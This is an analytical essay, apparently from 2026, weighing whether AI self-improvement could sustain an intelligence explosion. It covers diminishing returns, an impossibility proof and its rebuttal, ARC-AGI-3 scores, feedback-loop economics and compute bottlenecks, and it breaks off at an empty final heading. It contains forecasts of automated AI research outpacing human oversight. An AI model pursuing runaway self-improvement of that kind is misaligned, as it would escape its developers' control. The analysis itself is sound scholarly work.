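The first escape is already very large. Griffiths calculates that speaking the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take over 5,000 years at 150 words a minute. That is about 44 million hours, while a human life lasts less than a million. People can learn from so much less because they have strong inductive biases, meaning the factors other than data that shape what a learner concludes. Evolution supplied many of these biases, so a newborn does not start from nothing.

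Better communication could matter as much. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky recalls a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who had coordinated their moves online. People evidently pool their thinking badly. Machines that directly exchange what they have learned might do much better, although one chess game can't show how much better.

### Self-improvement without an explosion

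Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, questioned the step from self-improvement to explosion in an early 2018 post for Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. For more than 30 years, the playing strength of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. Felten measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which a player 100 points ahead should win 64 per cent of the time. If designing machines is like chess in this respect, intelligence (I) grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

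dI/dt = k log I

After a long time T, intelligence has grown roughly in proportion to T log T. Once I is large, its logarithm hardly changes, so the curve is close to a straight line. The table compares Felten's rule with three others. All four rules start at I = 10 with the same speed, and the entries show how many units of time each tenfold gain takes.

| Gain in I | Constant speed | Speed proportional to log I | Speed proportional to I | Speed proportional to I² |
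|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 39 | 24 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 391 | 147 | 10 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3,909 | 1,069 | 10 | 0.039 |

Under Felten's rule, the machine keeps improving itself, but each tenfold gain takes six or seven times as long as the last. Like Chalmers's series of shrinking gains, the rule shows how Good's unstated premise could fail. Felten finds diminishing returns of this kind very plausible, though he does not say that AI research obeys this rule. He thinks people who predict an explosion should explain why returns would not diminish in this way.

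Chess is weaker support for the rule than it looks, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so the straight line in Elo points is an exponential curve in odds. The same problem affects Kelly's claim that only the inputs to AI are growing exponentially, which relies on a similar pattern. Self-improvement depends on how much a more capable system adds to the next round of research, which chess ratings don't measure.

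### A proof about learning to be human

The most ambitious of the four arguments is a mathematical proof. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) sets out to prove that nobody can create human-like AI by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person can exist, but they ask how hard it would be to find.

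They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data consisting of situations paired with what people did in them. The engineer may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no longer than a fixed length, such that:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in that situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour chosen at random from B is in B_s. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, provided it doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complex. The program therefore only has to do slightly better than chance at behaving like a person, and the engineer only has to succeed some of the time.

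The proof works by contradiction:

1. In a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver receives examples with yes-or-no answers. Either some short program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the solver must find out which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had proved this problem intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that large cases are hopeless.
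3. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist.
4. The solver would then have a fast solution to an intractable problem, so no such learning method can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations, and that rigorous tests will show this.

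Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the third step. The examples in that step can follow almost any pattern a computer can generate, whereas Dr Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on arbitrary examples. Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for photographs", or even "whether a picture is mostly dark". The same reasoning would make those tasks intractable too, yet machines learn them. The proof does establish that no method can learn every pattern efficiently, but computer scientists already knew that.

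This is a worst-case result, which guarantees only that some hard cases exist. Guerzhoy compares it with deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. The general problem is hard, but it becomes easy if no condition has more than two parts. Human behaviour also has plenty of structure. Chess players, for example, obey the rules of chess. A learner whose inductive biases fit the structure of human behaviour may succeed where a blind search would fail. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

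Hard problems can often be made manageable by accepting a rough answer, but van Rooij and colleagues require so little accuracy that their result rules this out in the worst case. Useful performance is still possible if real problems are easier than the worst ones. Their result also describes how the amount of computation grows as situations become more complex, but not the point at which it becomes impractical. Finally, the result concerns imitating people, and a system that designs chips or proves theorems can be very useful without behaving like a person.

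Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the stronger claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They regard people and their surroundings as complex systems that no model can capture, partly because past statistics are an unreliable guide to how such systems will behave. But people cope with those surroundings without a complete model, so the argument needs a further reason why a machine could not cope in the same way, with partial models that it keeps correcting. Their dismissal of rising benchmark scores is easier to check. They attribute the rise to test questions leaking into training data, badly made tests and developers who optimise for the test.

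### The climb on ARC-AGI-3

Chollet designed his ARC tests to resist memorisation. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so the puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge. A foundation he helped to start introduced the third version in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of short games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two of the ten completed all its levels.

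The score for a level is the number of actions in a human baseline divided by the number the AI took, with the result squared. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25 per cent. Later levels count for more, so a model that completes only the first of five levels can earn at most 7 per cent for that game. In March 2026 the best models scored below 1 per cent.

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's own memory features |
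|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about three times as high |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July figures started a dispute about what the test measures. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI let its model keep its reasoning from one move to the next and summarise old material instead of losing it. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that a standard set-up without such features allows a fair comparison between developers. It now publishes both scores. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November figures are as quoted by Mowshowitz. The gap between the two columns partly supports Chollet's older argument, since the same model does much better in better surroundings.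 But OpenAI improved the surroundings with two software settings, so in this case the model's dependence on them was easy to satisfy.

The test's designers had expected AI to still need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. With the memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Chollet had earlier complained that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents this as a criticism of the industry's devotion to language models. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that in the spring he also said any rapid rise in scores on the new test would be real progress towards AGI, a criterion that has now been met.

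These results badly weaken the claim that systems descended from language models can only recombine what they have already seen. They also count against Landgrebe and Smith's explanation of rising scores, because the games were private and deliberately unlike the public ones. Heavy practice on similar puzzles could still have helped. The designers suspect that it inflated scores on the two earlier tests, where Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code in its reasoning although the prompt did not include it. The results barely affect the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, because ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system solves problems, not whether it behaves like a person. GPT-6 Astra kept its notes in an algebraic shorthand that it made up for each game.

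The argument from limited resources also holds in part. GPT-6 Astra needed little experience of each game, but the score doesn't count the vast amount of data used to train the model or the money spent on the run. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 if they completed it.

Learning from continuing experience remains largely untested. People can finish each game in about 20 minutes, the rules never change, and a model's notes in the standard set-up have to last for only one game. ARC Prize says that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI. A more demanding test would be to give a model an unfamiliar job for several months and compare its improvement with a new employee's, counting the cost of any retraining.

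## Calculating whether AI self-improvement sustains itself

Felten took his curve of diminishing returns from chess, but AI research has its own records, which show roughly how fast algorithms improve, how many people and chips that takes, and how much more researchers get done with a better model. Economists combine these records into a single number, the strength of the feedback loop. If it is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself, while if it is below 1, progress slows once companies stop adding people, chips and data.

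The loop has three steps:

1. Better algorithms raise capability. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a model of a given ability needs half as much compute to train, and a company can use the saving to train a more capable model on the same chips. By the reckoning of Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms alone cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 by 2026.
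2. A more capable model raises research output, because it writes more of the code and runs more of the experiments.
3. More research output brings better algorithms.

One force works against the loop. As algorithms improve, the next improvement tends to take more work.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known evidence for this comes from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with its results across industries, products and firms, and found that effort had risen substantially while results per researcher had fallen sharply. For example, doubling the density of computer chips about every two years, the pace known as Moore's Law, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

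In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues, partly from Moore's Law, that forecasts of self-improving AI far surpassing human intelligence rest on growth assumptions that their defenders have not supported. If researchers make the easy improvements first, each later improvement may take longer, even when machines are designing better machines. This is a good objection to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which assumes steady gains.

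The fact that research gets harder doesn't settle whether AI self-improvement sustains itself, because a self-improving AI also supplies more research. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the general claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but treats chips as perhaps the best evidence for it, and puts the growth in chip density at 35 per cent a year for 50 years. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over the four decades to 2014, which is only about 7 per cent a year. Each doubling of density therefore took about 17 per cent more researchers than the one before. If each doubling had itself produced 20 per cent more researchers, Moore's Law would have sped up without outside help, even though ideas were getting harder to find. For AI, the outcome depends on the same comparison between how much harder research gets and how much more of it AI supplies.

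### Deriving the condition

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, C for capability and R for research effort, which counts people, AI researchers and experiments together. Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model of innovation. A simple version of it is:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(φ − 1)

Here λ measures how much faster improvements come when research effort rises. Economists often put it below 1, because people working on the same problem at the same time duplicate each other's work. The other exponent, φ, measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last, as has happened with chips.

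AI closes the loop. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by n per cent, and that a 1 per cent rise in capability raises research effort by m per cent. Research effort then grows in line with A^(mn), and putting that into the formula gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λmn + φ − 1)

Growth gets faster as A rises only if the exponent is above zero. When φ is below 1, that is the same as:

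[λ/(1 − φ)] × m × n > 1

The fraction in brackets is the return to research, and we can find it without measuring λ and φ separately. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the extra research must have just offset the growing difficulty, so the fraction equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A return of 1 means that each time efficiency doubles, research effort must also double for the next doubling to take the same amount of time. For chips, the return is about 4.5.

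### Putting numbers into it

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and the chips available for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the ECI and assume that better algorithms raise it as much as the equivalent extra compute would. Across models, a doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 ECI points, which makes n about 6.5 in their units. In those units, m is the proportional rise in research effort that comes with one more ECI point.

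They have almost no direct evidence about m, so they work out how large it would have to be. For 1 × m × 6.5 to exceed 1, m must exceed about 0.15. This means a gain of one ECI point, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive (nearer 17 per cent with ordinary compounding).

To see how close the real figure is, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not yet clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In spring 2026, Anthropic engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, so the strength of the loop is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or just under 0.6. To reach 1 over the same stretch, research effort would have needed to rise about twelvefold.

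Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. The engineers were judging their own productivity, and faster engineering speeds up only part of research. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spreading those gains over the same 16 points would put the loop at only 0.14 to 0.28.

But the 9 per cent is an average, so it may understate the current effect of each point. Cunningham and colleagues expect that effect to be growing, as it evidently did between the first GPT models and the latest. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19 per cent, and the loop would already be at 1.1. Ruling that out would require measuring productivity after each release.

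The return to research is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows what each estimate would imply if research effort tripled every year and each ECI point added 9 per cent.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
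| 2.5-fold (the largest models) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The last row deserves some weight because the tenfold estimate is the newest and covers every stage of training. But research effort has probably also been growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort also rose tenfold in a year, the return would fall back to 1.

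A loop with a strength below 1 can still speed up progress a great deal while outside inputs keep growing. At a strength of 0.6, every 10 per cent of algorithmic progress produces another 6 per cent, which produces another 3.6 per cent, and so on, for a total of 25 per cent. Progress is then 2.5 times as fast as it would be with people and chips alone. *Iron Makes Iron* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, but that speed-up doesn't by itself show that the loop could run without new inputs.

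### What running the AI costs

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate m, from company budgets. A company that wants the most research for its money will keep moving funds between staff, experiments and AI until an extra pound does equal good in each. At that point, if AI takes 20 per cent of the budget, 1 per cent more AI raises research effort by 0.2 per cent. A better model counts as more AI, because each copy does more. This gives:

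m = γ × share of research spending that goes on running AI

The exponent γ (gamma) converts a model's quality into an equivalent number of copies. Estimates from 2023 put it between 0.15 and 0.3, which means that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the old model.

| | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share needed for the loop to sustain itself | 103% (impossible) | 51% |
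| Share that would match a gain of 9% per ECI point | 58% | 29% |

With γ at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI before the loop sustained itself. With γ at 0.15, even the whole budget would not be enough. No company publishes the share it spends this way. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, which is hard to reconcile with a fourfold gain in productivity. Either the engineers exaggerated that gain or the old values of γ are too small. The values may well be too small, because they combine two studies that used different tasks and models. A strong model may also solve problems that no number of copies of a weaker model could, and γ would be far higher for those problems.

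These calculations leave out the extra income from better models, which a company can spend on chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this economic loop and the research loop reinforce each other. In the extended formula of Cunningham and colleagues, a research loop of 0.6 and the economic loop would together reach 1 if one more ECI point raised a company's spending on training compute by only about 6 per cent. That seems achievable for a single company while revenues at leading developers triple every year, although investors pay for much of the spending and the whole industry can't buy more chips than factories make. The economic loop is also slower than the software loop, and it is not self-sustaining in the sense used here because it depends on new chips.

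### Why other estimates differ

Most of the more optimistic calculations assume that AI already does all the research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, make this assumption and also hold the stock of chips fixed. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that can run, so the full gain feeds back into research effort, and the result depends on how steeply returns diminish. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put the feedback loop above 1.

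Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned this into a forecast. They imagine that a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their measure of the loop, r, is the number of times software doubles when cognitive research effort doubles. They began with data on image recognition and adjusted it step by step:

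| Consideration | r after adjusting for it |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains also make models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Training runs stop getting bigger, so no easy gains appear at new sizes | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

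Each step is defensible, but the conclusion is sensitive to several that rest on judgement. Without the doubling for capability, r would be about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden allow for error by letting r range from 0.4 to 3.6, which puts the chance that it exceeds 1 at about 60 per cent. With the same spread around 0.6, the chance would be 27 per cent.

They combine r with guesses about the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software, and estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten would. Both figures apply only after full automation, so they can't be compared directly with forecasts for a particular date. For instance, a 2025 study by METR asked how likely it was that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029.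 Experts gave it a 20 per cent chance and practised forecasters 8 per cent.

Naam thinks today's loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2. In a follow-up article, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam calls this estimate tentative and cites figures from OpenAI. The company used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. That is about 7 per cent more experiments for each doubling of tokens. Replacing the spending share in the budget formula with this weak response gives a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, the same as Naam's range. The weak point of this calculation is that it measures research by the number of experiments, which a shortage of chips can hold down even while AI makes each experiment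 more useful.

Naam and the optimists also disagree about how much extra AI researchers add. In Eth and Davidson's illustration, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Naam cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues that assumes doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. The tests he reviews of large teams of agents show much smaller gains. On hard problems, each tenfold increase in agents adds about the same gain as the last, or a smaller one. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, but as Naam observes, we can't tell from the size of the team what the extra agents contributed. His evidence weakens forecasts that rely on huge numbers of copies. It matters less if progress comes from better models, because when extra copies add little, it takes a great many of them to match an improvement in quality.

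Using research spending, Garicano and Imas find that AI progress has become both faster and more expensive. The rising cost makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the calibration of Cunningham and colleagues, each doubling of efficiency requires twice as much research as the one before, but the loop would still pass 1 if AI supplied that research quickly enough.

### Full automation without an explosion

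Even with research fully automated, r could be below 1, in which case each doubling of software would take longer than the last. Automation would speed up progress once, and progress would then slow.

How much this matters depends on how far r is below 1. In Davidson and Houlden's model, with their middle value for the returns to parallel work, each doubling takes 2^(0.3(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. They suppose that software has been doubling every three months and that full automation initially makes progress eight times faster. The table shows how long the first 20 doublings after full automation would take if r stayed constant. At the earlier pace of one doubling every three months, they would take five years.

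| r | Change in the time per doubling | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer each time | 44 years |
| 0.8 | 5% longer | 13 months |
| 1.0 | none | 7.5 months |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 5.5 months |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 2.6 months |

The pace of progress does not change sharply as r crosses 1. Even at 0.8, where the loop is not self-sustaining, it would deliver five years of software progress in little more than one. At 1.2 the loop sustains itself, but most of its speed in the first months comes from the eightfold jump at the start. The size of that jump therefore matters at least as much as r. Davidson and Houlden put it between 2-fold and 32-fold, based on small surveys of researchers and simple models. It depends heavily on whether a fixed supply of chips can keep so many AI researchers busy. They also warn that the jump would be smaller if weaker AI had already made the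 easy improvements before full automation.

### Why an acceleration may not last

The loop can get stronger or weaker as it runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of its own development until the other parts limit further progress. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each costing £50 million, and AI can make only one of them cheaper.

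| Cost of the process AI improves | Total cost | Overall gain from the last step | Share of the cost AI can still reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50m | £100m | – | 50% |
| £5m | £55m | 1.8-fold | 9% |
| £0.5m | £50.5m | 1.09-fold | 1% |

Amdahl's law also applies to the feedback loop. The loop's strength depends on how much each improvement affects the whole system, which is proportional to the share in the last column. A loop that began with a strength of 1.5 would fall to about 0.3 after the first tenfold gain. It would recover only if AI became able to improve the other process as well.

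Some parts of the system also have little room to improve. If the programs that carry out a model's arithmetic already run at half of a chip's theoretical speed, they can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a machine can easily check the result, such as in making a finished model run faster. Designs for new kinds of model are harder to check. Rapid early gains in easily checked work are therefore weak evidence that the whole loop has passed 1, and it would help to know which kinds of algorithm are improving.

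Software as a whole must have a limit too. Davidson and Houlden guess that it is 6 to 16 years of progress away at the recent pace, partly by comparing the compute needed to train an AI with what a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches this limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 years of progress away, r drops below 1 after a sixth of that progress, which is less than two years' worth. Most of the remaining improvement would then come while progress was slowing, though progress might still be much faster than today.

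In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord adds a limit that most of these models leave out, which is the time each cycle of self-improvement takes (the generation time). The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped with the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a model before that model can do any research. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each cycle adds the square of its current level. In the continuous version, capability reaches infinity after one unit of time. In separate cycles, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, which is extremely fast but always finite.

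Ord proves that capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the improvement cycles shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. Bigger gains per cycle can't make up for cycles that stay long. Eth and Davidson respond to the worry about slow training by noting that more efficient algorithms can also shorten training runs. Ord accepts that this would help for a while, but expects the time per cycle to reach a minimum, which would end the most explosive phase. If a new model took at least three months to train and test, a year could hold only four generations of models. Changes to the software around a model take much less time, so the minimum depends on which kind of improvement is driving the loop.

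## Estimating how far compute and data hold back AI research

Eth and Davidson assume that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research, even if the number of chips stays fixed. This overestimates research output if researchers have to test most ideas to learn which ones work. Theory rarely predicts whether a change to a model's design or training data will help, so researchers train one model with the change and one without it, and compare them. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips per researcher. If a million AI researchers replace them, each has a tenth of a chip, and most of their ideas have to wait to be tested. AI researchers also run on chips, so past some point each additional one reduces the computing power available for experiments.

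Smaller experiments reduce the wait for compute, but their results can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good in small models but disappoint in large ones, according to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the extent to which more and better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

### A formula for the shortage

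Economists often describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, human or AI. All three are scaled so that their present level is 1. The weight α reflects how heavily research relies on compute, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 when compute and labour are complements (ρ below 0) and above 1 when they are substitutes (ρ above 0).

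To find the greatest possible speed-up, hold compute at 1 and let labour grow without limit. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, the labour term disappears, and the formula becomes:

greatest speed-up = α^(1/ρ)

With α at 0.5, the limit is 2 for ρ = −1, 4 for ρ = −0.5 and 32 for ρ = −0.2. When ρ is positive, there is no limit because L^ρ grows along with labour. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1 − α), which also has no limit, but with α at 0.5, making research ten times faster takes 100 times as much labour.

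| ρ | Speed-up with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

The top row is Amdahl's law for a job in which AI can speed up half of the work. The limit also depends heavily on α. At ρ = −0.2, it is about 8 if α is two-thirds, 32 if α is a half, and 243 if α is a third. Anyone who quotes a limit therefore needs evidence for both ρ and α.

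Most estimates of ρ come from outside AI. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives a range from −1.2 to −0.15 for labour and capital in the wider economy, which puts the maximum speed-up between about 2 and 100 times. Epoch AI had earlier based its argument on an estimate of −0.4 for American manufacturing. If AI research were like manufacturing, adding AI researchers without more chips could make it at most about six times faster, and it would then slow down as ideas got harder to find.

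### Two opposite answers from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily compute and staff can substitute for each other in AI research itself. They gathered 27 company-years of data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that a company buys the cheapest mix of staff and compute that will do the research it wants. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, the company buys more compute per researcher, and the size of that shift gives σ.

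They ran the calculation in two ways:

| What researchers need besides labour | Estimated σ | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | Labour and compute are strong substitutes |
| Experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs | −0.10 | Labour and experiments are almost perfect complements |

The second estimate of σ is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless they also run additional large experiments.

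The two versions give different answers because they price the same purchases differently. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. One version uses the price of a single calculation, which was falling fast, so the growing share implies that companies were substituting compute for labour. The other uses the price of an experiment at the scale of the largest models, which rose because those models grew faster than calculations got cheaper. For example, if chips halve in price while the largest training run needs ten times as much compute, an experiment on that scale costs five times as much as before. Measured this way, companies spent a larger share on compute as it got more expensive, which implies that they found it hard to replace.

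Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. They have better data for the one with raw compute, but adding the size of training runs to the equation changed the result completely, which should not have happened if that version were right. The version with large experiments has a worse problem. Companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, so the data cannot show how a company copes with fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

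If labour and compute are substitutes in AI research, an intelligence explosion is possible provided research returns are high enough. If they are complements, an explosion requires discoveries to make further discoveries easier (φ above 1), in which case a fixed number of human researchers could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this condition implausible, and the fact that each advance takes more research effort than the last also counts against it.

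### Making do with fewer or smaller experiments

Davidson accepts that compute is the best objection to a software-driven explosion, but thinks that figures from the wider economy exaggerate the bottleneck. One reason is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so an input that sceptics treat as fixed grows.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that these do not become more numerous. Davidson responds that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so large experiments became scarcer, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a rigid limit, but weaker evidence about what would happen with fixed resources, because companies were also adding staff and chips throughout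 those years.

AI researchers could also choose better experiments, stop failing ones early and tune every part of the software. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. The manufacturing figure allows a sixfold speed-up only with unlimited labour, so if the guess is roughly right, that figure is too pessimistic for AI. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and the formula does not distinguish a better researcher from several ordinary ones.

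Davidson's objection to extrapolating from the economic estimates is harder to answer. The estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research might multiply labour by thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks, possibly because firms reorganise to use whatever has become plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise research in days or weeks. This assumes that the AI could find better ways of working by thought alone, but it might need chips to test them.

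Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He sees little difference within this range in the early stages of an explosion, but in the table, 1,000 times today's labour gives a speed-up of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if it is 0.

Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula sits at the optimistic end, assumes in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the pace of research is proportional to:

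labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Greenblatt estimates that if staff work four times as fast, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes roughly a third of AI progress to bigger training runs, which extra labour does not speed up, so overall progress becomes 1.75 times as fast. He is unsure of the exponents in his formula and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for labour, which would put the research speed-up between 1.5 and 2.6. METR (2026) similarly guesses that doubling the pace of research takes a 3.5-fold gain in researchers' productivity. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

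### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Some innovations help large models much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach and colleagues, which the Epoch AI essay discusses in detail, compares two language model designs. The older design, the LSTM, processes text one word at a time, while the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, can process a whole passage at once.

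| Training compute | Efficiency gain from the newer design |
|---|---|
| 10^15 operations | 6.3-fold |
| 3 × 10^16 operations | 26-fold |
| 10^23 operations (extrapolated) | over 20,000-fold |

Between the two measured points, the advantage grew about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Most of the extrapolated gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, while other innovations added little.

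This could hold back automated research in two ways. First, good ideas may fail in small trials. A design might be half as efficient as the standard one in a small trial, but gain 2.6-fold relative to it with every tenfold increase in compute. In a training run 1,000 times larger, it would be almost nine times as efficient as the standard design, but nobody would know unless someone paid for the larger run. For example, training models to reason step by step might have looked like a waste of time with models the size of GPT-2.

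Past progress may also be a poor guide to what research alone can achieve. If efficiency rose partly because companies kept training larger models, the usual calculations attribute to research some gains that came from chips. Davidson's argument from history has the same weakness, because the growth in training runs that made large experiments scarcer may also have produced some of the progress he observed.

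The evidence for scale dependence is still thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 10^18 operations, so their main figure extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. They did not test improvements in data experimentally, and they left out training after the initial stage. Epoch AI's essay also notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale dependence does. The essay considers an explosion less likely because of scale dependence, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Davidson puts a similar outcome at 10 to 40 per cent, so the two disagree less than their arguments suggest.

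### What Anthropic's figures add

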